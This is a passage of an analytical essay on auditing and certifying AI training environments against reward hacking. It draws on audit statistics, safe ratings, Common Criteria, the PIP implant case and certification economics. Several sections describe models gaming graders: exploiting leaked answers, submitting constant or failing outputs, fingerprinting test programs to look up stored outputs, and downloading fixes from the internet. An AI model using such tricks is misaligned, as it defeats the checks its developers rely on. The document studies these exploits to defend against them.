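Suppose again that a model finds a flaw once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that n attempts all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.74 for an audit of 300 attempts, so the audit will probably miss the flaw. For 6,400 training rollouts it is only 0.002, and the model will find the flaw about six times on average.

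A lab gets through 6,400 rollouts quickly. Erdil and colleagues assume that each task is used five times, with 64 rollouts each time. That makes 320 rollouts per task, so 20 tasks produce 6,400. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a large open model, each training step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, so 6,400 is about a quarter of one step.

The calculation assumes that the 20 tasks share the flaw. If only one task has it, 320 rollouts find it with a probability of 27%, about the same as the audit's 26%. Training has an advantage over the audit mainly on flaws that many tasks share, such as those in a test runner or feedback message that the vendor copied from task to task. These flaws also do the most harm, so an auditor with few attempts should look for them first.

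An audit that finds no successful exploits still limits how high the exploit rate could plausibly be. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the audit would have had at least a 95% chance of finding an exploit.

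| Clean attempts | Ceiling on the rate (3/n) | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 flaw | Expected hacks in 6,400 rollouts if the rate is at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.90 | 192 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.74 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.37 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 6 |
| 19,200 | 0.016% | almost 0 | 1 |

The auditor needs three times as many attempts as the training run has rollouts to bring the expected number of hacks in training down to one. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, at the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues used, the audit would cost $28,800 and the training $9,600. Nobody would buy such an audit for a single run. It might be worth buying if many buyers shared the cost, but each buyer would add more rollouts, which would increase the number of attempts needed.

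*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to learn more from a small sample than counting successes alone allows. The method estimates how likely each test query is to elicit the unwanted behavior, then extrapolates from the queries most likely to do so to a much larger number of queries. It was designed for publicly deployed models, and it assumes that the sample represents later queries and that the extreme values follow a particular mathematical form. A certifier could try it on graders, but would still depend on assumptions, though different ones.

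The 3/n rule also relies on strong assumptions. Attempts must be independent and equally likely to succeed, and the auditor and the model in training must be equally capable attackers.

Zeng and colleagues' results show that the chance of success varies widely between tasks. If every informed attempt by Opus 5 on the hardened Terminal Bench tasks had the same 63.1% chance of success, three attempts would beat 95% of tasks. They beat only 71.6%, so some tasks must be beaten almost every time while others usually resist. An auditor who spreads 300 attempts over 100 tasks has only three for each, and three failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% on that task. The 1% ceiling applies to the average over the collection, and the rate on any single task could be much higher.

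### Training reinforces what it finds

The other departure from independent draws is worse for the buyer. Training makes each hack it rewards more frequent, whereas an audit does not change the attacker. If a hack's rate started at one in 1,000 and doubled with each training step, it would pass one half after nine steps.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded this process in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier with more rollouts per task and when easy problems came before hard ones, and it varied between runs with identical settings. The models had only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so the timings won't transfer directly to a large lab's run. The dependence on settings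 still matters to a certifier, because the buyer chooses those settings after reading the certificate and may keep them secret.

The model's earlier training can matter even more. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, only two of eight ordinary models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Models first fine-tuned on data that included some hacks still began with a hacking rate of almost zero, so a few hundred trial rollouts at that point would have looked nearly clean. But they learned to exploit the grader within 100 steps, and two of them ended with hacking rates above 96%.

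Rare flaws can also stay hidden. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave graders deliberate biases, for instance towards a polite closing tone. In two settings, the rewarded behavior was very unusual for the kind of task, and the model never exploited the bias in a training run of normal length. The paper suggests that the model would have needed much more time to come across the behavior, but has not tested this with longer runs. Reinforcement therefore makes training more dangerous than the simple arithmetic suggests only after a hack has appeared.

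### The case for an informed auditor

The 300-attempt audit looks weak because the calculation assumes the auditor's only advantage is the ability to keep trying. A real auditor can also tell its attacker to cheat, show it the grader's code and the reference solution, and pass on tricks from other environments. A model in training, by contrast, mostly tries to do the task and comes across a trick by accident.

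If an informed attacker finds a given flaw k times as often per attempt as the model in training, then 300 audit attempts are equivalent to 300 × k rollouts. To match the 19,200 attempts in the table above, k has to be 64.

On the hardened Terminal Bench tasks, giving Opus 5 the grader's code raised its rate of successful hacks per attempt from 12.1% to 63.1%, a factor of about five. On KernelBench, none of the 159 attempts without the code succeeded, and even the highest success rate consistent with that result implies that the code raised the rate by a factor of at least 43. Both comparisons understate an auditor's advantage over a model that hasn't been told to cheat, because Opus 5 was told to cheat both with and without the code.

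Rajan reports that on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, models told to cheat succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to the public leaderboard, a strict review confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). The first rate is per task and the second is per patch. The second is also a minimum, because a separate audit with a looser rule rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Still, the strict count suggests that models exploit a flaw much less often when nobody asks them to.

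A factor of 64 is therefore plausible for familiar kinds of flaws, and a buyer may learn more from a few hundred informed attempts than from thousands of ordinary rollouts. The argument fails when the auditor has almost no chance of finding the flaw. More attempts won't help if the attacker never thinks to look for it, or if it appears only after hours of work by several agents under conditions the audit did not reproduce.

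### What happened in the Avalon-M1 run

A recent training run allows a rough test. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, General Reasoning, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The run lasted 200 steps and drew 30,509 tasks from 147 environments. The company audited the environments before training, then examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Even the smallest review was more than 30 times the size of a 300-attempt audit. By the end, the company had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

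Much of the total has nothing to do with cheating, so it is weaker evidence against auditing in advance than it looks. 49 repositories received fixes for crashes and lost sessions, and 34 received fixes for wrong or impossible grading. The most common hack relied on a leaked answer, which 60 repositories returned to the model in some form, often in feedback or error messages. One set of coding tasks listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt. In 16 repositories, giving the same answer every time earned much of the score. In one environment, a program that reported an error for every input got 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score.

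An informed auditor should catch most such faults in an afternoon by reading the feedback and submitting an empty answer, a constant answer and one that always fails. Zarov and colleagues do not say how they audited the environments beforehand, what attacker they used or how many attempts it had. Several public environments were also added after the run had started. The 305 fixes are therefore strong evidence that the earlier checks were inadequate, but weaker evidence that a thorough audit would have missed the same faults.

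In one environment that asks for a C compiler, the designers foresaw that a model might store the expected outputs, so they graded it on copies of the test programs that differed only in names and spacing. One agent stripped out the names and spacing, computed a fingerprint of what remained and used it to look up the stored output. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. An auditor with the grader's code might have seen the weakness, but would have had to invent the same attack against a defence that looked adequate.

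Repairs also shifted the cheating to other methods. After the team removed later versions of the code from one collection's history, 24 of 66 sessions in a single audit downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A certificate that covered only the first repair would have been out of date as soon as the model tried downloading the code.

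Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model being trained. Their experience supports this in that the model makes many attempts and keeps trying, but it doesn't show that the model finds more faults per attempt. Training is also an expensive way to discover that a feedback message contains the answer. It makes sense for a certifier to remove the faults that informed attackers can find on a small budget, and for the lab to keep watching the rollouts for the rest.

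*MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi used a model solely to find exploits in its training environments. The team fixed what the model found and ran it again, repeating this until it could no longer exploit any environment. The team kept auditing during training because the model being trained was changing and might discover shortcuts that the attacker had missed.

Xiaomi later released environments to the public, and General Reasoning used them in the Avalon-M1 run. Zarov and colleagues found the finished solution in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth, on a branch of the project's history inside the model's workspace. Xiaomi's report describes removing this kind of material. Xiaomi's attacker may have missed the branch, or the released files may differ from the ones it tested. A buyer can't tell which from either report, so a certificate has to identify the exact files the certifier attacked,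 the attacker, and the attacker's budget.

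## How testing laboratories certify products that can be defeated

No safe keeps out every burglar, and the laboratories that test safes do not claim otherwise. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that safes differ in how long a break-in should take, what resources it requires and how much evidence it leaves. A safe's rating therefore states how long the safe should resist a given set of tools. A useful grade for a training environment would similarly state how much attack effort it should withstand. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, uses points to rate how much effort an attack requires.

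### What a safe rating measures

The best-known burglary ratings for safes in the United States come from UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories. According to *Safes 101*, a guide from the insurer Jewelers Mutual, a safe rated TL-30X6 is rated to resist tools (TL) for 30 minutes on all six sides (X6). TR means torch-resistant.

In the TL-15 test, two people have 15 minutes to attack the safe with hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet, picks, pressure devices and drills with bits of up to half an inch. Only time spent on the attack itself counts. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains that the safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of six square inches, about the area of a circle 2¾ inches across. Unlike most burglars, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test begins, according to Safe and Vault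 Store, a dealer.

UL has a separate standard for lighter containers, which most people call gun safes. The *Standards Update Notice* (2019) from Intertek, another testing company, gives the rules for the standard's three levels.

| Rating | Net working time | Testers | Main tools | The container fails if testers open the door or make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun safe, level I | 5 minutes | 1 | Hand tools up to 18 inches long, quarter-inch drill | a hole 4 inches across |
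| Gun safe, level II | 10 minutes | 2 | Common hand tools, picks, half-inch drill, pressure devices | a hole of 6 square inches in the door or front |
| Gun safe, level III | 10 minutes | 2 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | a hole of 2 square inches in the door or body |
| TL-15 | 15 minutes | 2 | Hand tools, picks, half-inch drill, pressure devices | a hole of 6 square inches in the door or front |
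| TL-30 | 30 minutes | 2 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | a hole of 6 square inches in the door or front |

Levels II and III both last ten minutes, so the time alone does not show which container is stronger. The unit can also mislead. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*, a seller's page, calls TL-15 a 15-man-minute test, but two people working for 15 minutes use 30 man-minutes. A certifier of environments could cause the same confusion by reporting "300 attempts" without saying whether that is per task or in total.

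A burglar will also choose the easiest way in. Testers for plain TL-15 and TL-30 ratings attack only the door and front face, so the owner learns little about the back from those ratings. Blaze adds that most commercial safes have a lock that a practised person can open by manipulation, working out the combination from small movements of the dial. This leaves no evidence, even on a container that would take great effort to break open. Certifiers can address this by rating each kind of attack separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, an American rule on storing controlled drugs, requires a small safe or cabinet to resist 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry, 10 man-minutes of forced entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation.

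A test can also measure the wrong quantity. UL's standard for common safe locks requires at least 1,000,000 combinations. But the lock may accept a number that is slightly off, and manufacturers advise owners to avoid many combinations. Blaze calculates that an owner who follows typical advice has only 22,330 distinct choices on a lock with the loosest permitted dial. Judging a grader by its number of tests would be a similar mistake, because a grader with a thousand tests may still accept the same wrong answer as one with ten.

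Blaze warns against treating the rated minutes as a guarantee. Better tools could shorten a break-in, so the rating is not a firm minimum. It also does not predict how long a real burglary would take, because the laboratory gives its attackers unusually good conditions. A government container rated at zero minutes against forced entry may take an hour or more to open in the field. The ratings are mainly useful for comparing one safe with another, and a lab choosing between two vendors needs the same kind of comparison.

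### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria scores attacks by what they require. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs) and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, gives the range of points for the first four.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Closest equivalent for a grader |
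|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) | Attempts and computing time |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) | The attacking model |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) | Sight of the grader's code and the reference solution |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | How often the attacker can submit an answer and see the reward |

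Before equipment is counted, an attack that an amateur can carry out in a few days with public information and unlimited access scores 1 point. An attack that needs more than six months, several experts, critical secrets and difficult access scores 19 + 8 + 11 + 10 = 48. Evaluators use the total to place the attack at one of five levels defined in the scheme's handbook, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The levels are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

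A certificate then claims resistance up to a chosen level. FMV, the Swedish certification body, also requires evaluators to report known weaknesses that an attacker one level higher could exploit. For a product certified to resist Basic attackers, for example, the evaluator must report weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but need not report those that only a stronger attacker could. An environment certifier could easily adopt this rule by certifying the result on one budget and listing the exploits it found on the next larger one.

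The smartcard rules in Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) score the work of finding an attack and the work of repeating it separately, then add the points. An attack that took months to find may be easy to repeat once someone has published a script. Reward hacking is similar, because a flaw that took thousands of rollouts to find takes almost no effort to exploit again. For an environment, the effort needed to find a flaw is therefore the more useful measure.

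For environments, a certifier should publish each part of the budget separately instead of adding the parts into one total. Opus 5's results on KernelBench showed that access to the grader's code can matter more than many extra attempts, and a buyer could not see this from a total.

### Versions and expiry

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard to update, whereas connected devices regularly receive patches. With each patch, the owner of a certified device must choose between the version the laboratory tested and the version with the latest repairs. Safes have a simpler form of this problem, since a new version of a safe does not inherit the old version's listing, according to a proposal hosted by Packet Storm to rate computer security the way UL rates safes.

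Certificates can also become outdated when the test changes. UL's *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) explains that UL had a single five-minute test for gun safes before 2016. UL introduced the three levels in September 2016. In December 2019, Intertek announced that it would withdraw older listings on 23 August 2020 unless the products met the revised rules. Some products could therefore keep a listing under the old test for almost four years after UL replaced it. That delay may be acceptable for gun safes, but several generations of AI models that could attack an environment would appear in the same period.

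### Who stands behind the mark

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers, who lost money when dangerous equipment burned down a building. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's authorised history, describes how insurers brought the electrical engineer William Merrill to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair. He then founded a testing bureau with backing from insurers and some electrical manufacturers. Its first report, in March 1894, examined a paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill confirmed that it was fireproof but rejected the other claim. In 1895 his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

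A test of one sample does not show whether the factory makes the next thousand units the same way, so in 1906 UL started a label service that combined laboratory tests with factory visits. An inspector checked the first lot of goods against a handbook written for that product, then returned regularly. UL also retested products at least once a year. By the early 1920s its inspectors were visiting thousands of factories. Councils of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the laboratory's findings.

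About half of the products that manufacturers submitted passed, and the manufacturer paid either way. The company's history is not a neutral source on this, but a failure rate of about half is some evidence that manufacturers could not simply buy the label.

Accreditation bodies check the laboratory itself by examining its staff, equipment and methods, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A security laboratory may also have to prove its skill at attacking. For example, to be authorised for the highest level of testing under the European Union's version of Common Criteria, it must show that its trial attacks are strong enough for that level. An accreditor could test an environment certifier in a similar way by giving it 50 graders, 20 of them with planted flaws, and counting the flaws it finds and the sound graders it wrongly reports.

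A laboratory accredited as able to do the work may still not do the right work on a given product. The breast implant case in France depended on that difference.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. European law required an outside assessment before PIP could sell them, so it hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV was a notified body, a private organisation that a government authorises to check medical devices against European rules.

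PIP filled implants with a cheaper, undeclared silicone gel. Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* reports that 300,000 women received such implants, and that about a quarter of those later removed had ruptured. Police found that PIP's employees hid evidence of the cheaper gel before TÜV's annual inspections. A court jailed PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, for four years. According to Medical Xpress (2013), more than 16,000 women had their implants removed by November 2013, although health officials estimated that the gel was not toxic and did not think it raised the risk of breast cancer.

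TÜV's assessment focused on PIP's documents and quality system. Lawyers for patients and distributors argued that TÜV had never checked the implants themselves, although it could have tested samples or visited unannounced. TÜV's lawyers replied that this had never been its job, and TÜV maintained that nobody in its position could have discovered the fraud. That claim seems too strong, because PIP could clear away the cheap gel before an announced inspection but could not have removed it from implants already in hospitals.

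The courts disagreed about how much TÜV had to do. In 2013, a court in Frankenthal, Germany, found no breach of duty, and an appeal court agreed. Germany's highest civil court then asked the European Court of Justice in 2015 what patients could expect from a notified body, according to the law firm CMS. The European court answered in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). It left the conditions of liability to national courts. Taylor Wessing (2017), another law firm, expected this to create more uncertainty.

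The French civil courts changed direction several times:

- In 2013 a court of first instance ordered TÜV and its French affiliate to make initial compensation payments.
- The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports its view that TÜV did not have to take samples or test implants already on the market.
- In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned the Aix ruling. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, explains that when evidence suggests a device may break the rules, the notified body should inspect the devices and the records of raw materials, and visit unannounced.
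- In January 2021 an appeal court in Versailles cleared TÜV because it had not known of any such evidence. An appeal court in Paris later ruled against the company, which cites the Versailles decision in its own defence in TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*.

The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* says this finding became final in 2018.

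So a certifier can follow the required procedure and miss a fraud for years, and courts may still disagree about whether it owes anyone compensation. TÜV was legally required to investigate further only once there were warning signs, and an inspector who announces each visit and doesn't open the product is unlikely to see many. Patients couldn't negotiate these terms, but AI labs could require a certifier to test the delivered product and to reopen its inquiry whenever a buyer reports a hack.

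### A specimen certificate

An environment certifier could put these elements on a single page. The product, dates and results below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | 1,000 coding tasks, with their graders, software and reference solutions |
| Version | Hash of all files: 9f3a…c271. The certificate also lists the exact version of every outside service and grader model |
| Sample | 200 tasks, which the certifier drew at random |
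| Attacker | Claude Sonnet 5.5, with instructions to cheat |
| Access | Round A: the task and its tools. Round B: also the grader's code and the reference solution |
| Attempts | Three per task in each round, 1,200 in total |
| Definition of an exploit | The grader accepts an answer that fails on a case in the task description |
| Exploits found | Round A: 6 tasks (3%; plausible range 1 to 6%). Round B: 38 tasks (19%; plausible range 14 to 25%) |
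| False rejects | 7 of 100 right answers by engineers who had not seen the reference solution (7%; plausible range 3 to 14%) |
| Not tested | Attacks by teams of agents; faults under heavy load |
| Follow-up | The certifier checks a buyer's copy each month and investigates every reported exploit |
| Validity | 1 October 2026 to 1 January 2027, or until any file changes |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the files. Any change to a file produces a different code, so a lab can confirm in seconds that it received what the certifier tested. PIP's customers had no comparable way to check the gel. But the hash covers only the files. If the grader is an AI model on another company's server, that company could update the model without changing the hash, so the certificate lists such services separately.

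The certificate counts only confirmed exploits, because attackers told to cheat sometimes solve the task instead. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, 4,848 attempts passed the graders, and the AI judge classified only 75% of them as hacks.

If the vendor fixes only the 38 tasks beaten in round B, the attacker could still beat about 152 of the 800 tasks outside the sample, assuming the same success rate. The certifier should therefore draw a new sample after the repairs. Otherwise, the vendor will have an incentive to fix only the tasks listed in the report.

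Automated attacks can be cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model fees, about 30 cents a task, for three attacker runs on 49 tasks and the scripts that checked the results. Attacks by agents that work for an hour would cost more. The largest expense would probably be the 100 independent answers needed to measure the false-reject rate. If each answer took an engineer two hours, that measurement alone would take 200 hours.

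### Where the comparison with safes breaks down

Ratings for safes depend on burglars' tools changing slowly. Blaze calls this assumption "perhaps tenuous" even for safes, and it fails for AI models, which improve much faster than burglars do. Rajan's audit showed this in the jump from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5. Zeng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in their initial audit and the newer Opus 5 to test the repaired environments, so a leading attacker model had been superseded before the project was finished.

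A burglar also has little opportunity to practise on a particular safe, whereas a model may attempt the same task hundreds of times and learn from every reward. A combination lock's protection against guessing depends on the attacker getting tired. Nobody would try tens of thousands of combinations by hand, but Blaze notes that a robotic dialler can work through most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

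A safe rating of 15 minutes is useful partly because an alarm can bring guards in ten. A lab can respond in a similar way during training by reading rollouts and stopping the run when it sees cheating. General Reasoning examined its sessions every one to three days, which is long enough for a model to practise a new trick thousands of times. A certificate for the same environment therefore provides less protection to a lab that rarely reads its rollouts.

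UL can test one safe and then check that the factory keeps building it to the same design. But 1,000 tasks may have 1,000 different graders, so a certifier that tests a random sample learns little about any one of the tasks left out.

In other respects, software is easier to certify. Testing a safe can ruin it, while an auditor can attack identical copies of an environment as often as the budget allows. The auditor can also easily repeat the attack with a new model, which suggests that expiry should depend on how new models perform rather than on a fixed period. The three-month period in the specimen is a guess. The certifier could instead keep a secret set of 50 tasks from the environment and run each major new model on them when it is released. The certificate would lapse if a new model beat clearly more of the tasks than the attacker named on the certificate did. At Rajan's prices, each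 check would cost about $15 in model fees.

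## What a certifier chooses to reveal

The specimen certificate lists two exploit rates and a false-reject rate. Labs would want all three, but a certifier funded by fees may earn more by publishing less. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1990s.

An early model by Gary Biglaiser (1993) has an expert middleman, who buys goods and resells them, in place of a certifier. He handles far more goods than any single buyer, so learning to judge quality is worthwhile for him even when it would not be for them. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, a set of lecture slides by McClure (2015), lists this among the models in which a go-between keeps sellers of poor goods out of the market. A middleman for environments would be left with any product that labs refused to buy. A certifier never owns the product and sells only a statement about it, so it has to decide how much the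 statement should contain.

### Why a monopolist reveals so little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier often does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. The model has a seller who knows the quality of its product, buyers who do not, and a certifier who can discover it. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, set out the order of moves in a general version that covers Lizzeri's:

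1. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which fixes what the certificate will report for each level of quality.
2. The seller, knowing its quality, decides whether to pay for certification.
3. If the seller pays, the certifier inspects the product and publishes what the rule prescribes.
4. Buyers see the certificate, or see that there is none, and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

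The certifier keeps to its rule even if a seller offers a bribe, an assumption that the next section drops.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, inspection is free, and an unsold product is worth nothing to its seller. If the certifier publishes exact quality for a fee f, a seller of quality q gets q − f with a certificate. Without one, it gets the average value of all uncertified products. If only sellers with quality above x certify, that average is x/2. The seller at x is indifferent when x − f = x/2, so x = 2f. A share 1 − 2f of sellers then certifies, and the certifier earns f(1 − 2f) per seller in the market. Revenue is highest at f = 1/4, when half the sellers certify and the certifier earns 1/8 per seller in the market.

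If the certificate reports only that quality is above a pass mark p, certified products sell for the average quality above it, (1 + p)/2, and uncertified ones for the average quality below it, p/2. The difference is always 1/2, so the certifier can charge 1/2 at any pass mark, and a lower mark means more sellers pay.

| What the certificate reports | Fee | Share of sellers who certify | Revenue per seller in the market |
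|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Quality is above 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Quality is above 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Quality is above 0.01 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.495 |
| Nothing | up to 0.5 | 100% | up to 0.5 |

If 1 stands for a contract worth $1 million, the certifier earns $125,000 per vendor from the exact certificate and up to $500,000 from the empty one. Vendors pay so that buyers won't assume they are the worst. In the last row, each vendor pays $500,000 for the certificate, sells for $500,000 and keeps nothing, and buyers learn nothing.

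### How much depends on what buyers believe

The last row works only if buyers treat an uncertified product as worthless. When every seller certifies, buyers never see an uncertified product that could prove them wrong. If buyers instead assumed that an uncertified product was average, they would pay 1/2 for it, no seller would pay for an empty certificate, and the certifier would earn nothing. Both outcomes are consistent with rational bidding. Pollrich and Strausz assume the pessimistic belief, under which the certifier earns the most. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, likewise set aside outcomes in which nobody certifies because buyers never expect certification.

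A low pass mark supports the belief a little, because some uncertified products are then actually bad, but a few sellers staying away is enough to undermine it. If the pass mark is 0.01 and one in ten of the sellers who could pass doesn't apply, regardless of quality, most uncertified products are ordinary and sell for about 0.46. A certificate then raises the price by only 0.05, so nobody would pay 0.5 for it. With a pass mark of 0.5 and the same share of sellers staying away, a certificate still raises the price by about 0.45.

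Most vendors would ignore a new environment certifier at first, so it could not survive by selling certificates that reveal almost nothing. It would have to set a standard that many products fail. It would be tempted to lower that standard later, once almost every vendor held a certificate and labs had stopped considering vendors without one.

### Harmful products, informed buyers and other fees

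Some environments have negative value because they damage the model. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −1/2 to 1, and labs refuse any product they expect to do harm. A certifier that passes everything above 0 can charge a fee of 1/2, which two thirds of vendors pay, so it earns an average of 1/3 across all vendors. It would earn only 1/4 if it passed everything, and 1/6 if it published exact quality. A pass mark above 0 also earns less than 1/3, because it turns away vendors who would have paid. The most profitable rule therefore excludes only the harmful products and reveals nothing more about the others. Pollrich and Strausz quote Lizzeri's description of this result, that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". Such a certificate would protect labs from harmful products but wouldn't help them choose between vendors that pass.

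Labs know more than the buyers in this model, since they can test sample tasks on their own AI models. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, assumes that buyers have rough estimates of quality and finds that even a monopoly certifier may then publish a ranking with several levels. A lab's trial runs may therefore make the certificate more informative, as well as improving the lab's own judgement.

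The monopolist's vagueness also depends on charging every seller the same fee. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier who can charge by grade does equally well by publishing exact quality. In the first example, it would charge 0.8 to a seller of quality 0.8 and 0.2 to a seller of quality 0.2, and again earn 1/2 on average. But charging more for better grades gives the certifier a reason to inflate them, which is why reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Such a rule also pushes an honest monopolist towards vaguer certificates, a drawback its supporters may not expect.

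### What competition does

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. When a monopolist charges 1/2 for a certificate that reveals almost nothing, a seller of quality 0.9 keeps almost nothing after the fee. A rival that publishes exact quality for a fee of 0.1 would leave that seller with 0.8. Once the best sellers switch to the rival, buyers expect less of products with the old certificate, so the next best sellers have a reason to switch too.

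The market for environments has a few dozen small, specialised vendors and may not be able to support several certifiers. If it can support only one, labs will have to demand detail themselves.

### When vendors choose their quality

So far the seller's quality has been fixed, but real vendors decide how long to spend attacking their own graders, and a certificate can change that decision. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose quality after seeing the certifier's fee and disclosure rule. Sellers differ in their cost of producing quality.

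Without a certifier, buyers cannot see a product's quality, so the seller cannot get a higher price by improving it. The seller therefore produces quality of zero, and buyers bid zero. A certificate that every product received would not change this, so the certifier has to reveal something about quality before anyone will pay for its service.

Certification raises quality in this model, but not to the level vendors would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves. For example, suppose a vendor of skill t spends θ²/(2t) to reach quality θ, buyers pay θ for it, and skill is spread evenly between 1 and 2. If buyers saw quality directly, each vendor would improve its product until one more unit of quality cost as much as it earned, which happens at θ = t. Under a monopoly certifier, the general formula in McClure's slides gives θ = t²/2 for these costs.

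| Vendor's skill | Quality without a certifier | Quality with a monopoly certifier | Quality if buyers could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The certifier can reach this outcome by publishing exact quality and charging a fee that rises with it. For the least skilled vendor, the fee takes half the value of any further improvement, so that vendor stops improving its product early. The certifier accepts this loss because it wants to charge skilled vendors more. Skilled vendors could avoid the higher fee by making a lower-quality product, but holding down quality at the low end makes that less attractive. The certifier can earn the same by charging a flat fee and sometimes issuing a blank report, less often for better products.

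This model seems closer to the environment trade than Lizzeri's first one, and it is more hopeful. It predicts that even a monopoly certifier that cares only about profit would make vendors more careful than they are when nobody can see their care. The gain would be smallest among less skilled vendors, which probably supply many of the cheap tasks sold in bulk.

### Coarse grades from a certifier that wants to inform

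A certifier might publish coarse grades even if it cared only about informing buyers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume such a certifier, and assume that applying has a fixed cost to sellers in money and trouble. A mediocre seller will not apply if its mediocrity will be published, but it may well apply for a plain "pass" that groups its product with better ones. Buyers can then infer from its application that it is not among the worst.

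With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact grading attracts only sellers above 2c, as in the fee calculation above. Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare it with a plain pass mark at 0.5 and with an "honors" scheme, which reports a pass between c and 2c and exact quality above 2c. They measure how far buyers' estimates are from the truth by the average squared error:

| Scheme | Formula | Error if c = 0.25 | Error if c = 0.4 |
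|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 2c³/3 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 1/48 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Honors | c³/6 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

With this distribution of quality, honors grading cuts the error of exact grading by three quarters, because it still reports exact results for the top sellers and draws in others who would not have applied. With other distributions, a plain pass mark can be best when applying is expensive, but exact grading for everyone is never best in the model.

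They also looked at environmental labels in OECD countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. This fits their theory, but five mandatory labels is a small sample, and they concede that governments may choose to mandate labels where quality is easy to measure. They add that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories usually keep exact test results confidential.

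For environments, the argument for coarse grades looks fairly weak. Suppose an audit costs a vendor $25,000 in fees and staff time and a good product brings in $500,000. Then c is 0.05, and exact grading would deter only the worst tenth of vendors from seeking certification. The argument also assumes that the certifier needs the vendor's cooperation. If a lab can give the certifier its own copy, the vendor's reluctance no longer matters, which is relevant to who should order the certificate. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also measure quality on a single scale, which they say does not suit products that one fault can disqualify. An environment can have such a fault, for example if its error messages reveal the answers.

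### Vendors that do not know their own quality

In Lizzeri's model, a seller who knows its product would fail never applies, so every applicant passes. But Underwriters Laboratories rejected about half of the products manufacturers submitted. The manufacturers of the rejected products either misjudged the standard or did not know how good their products were.

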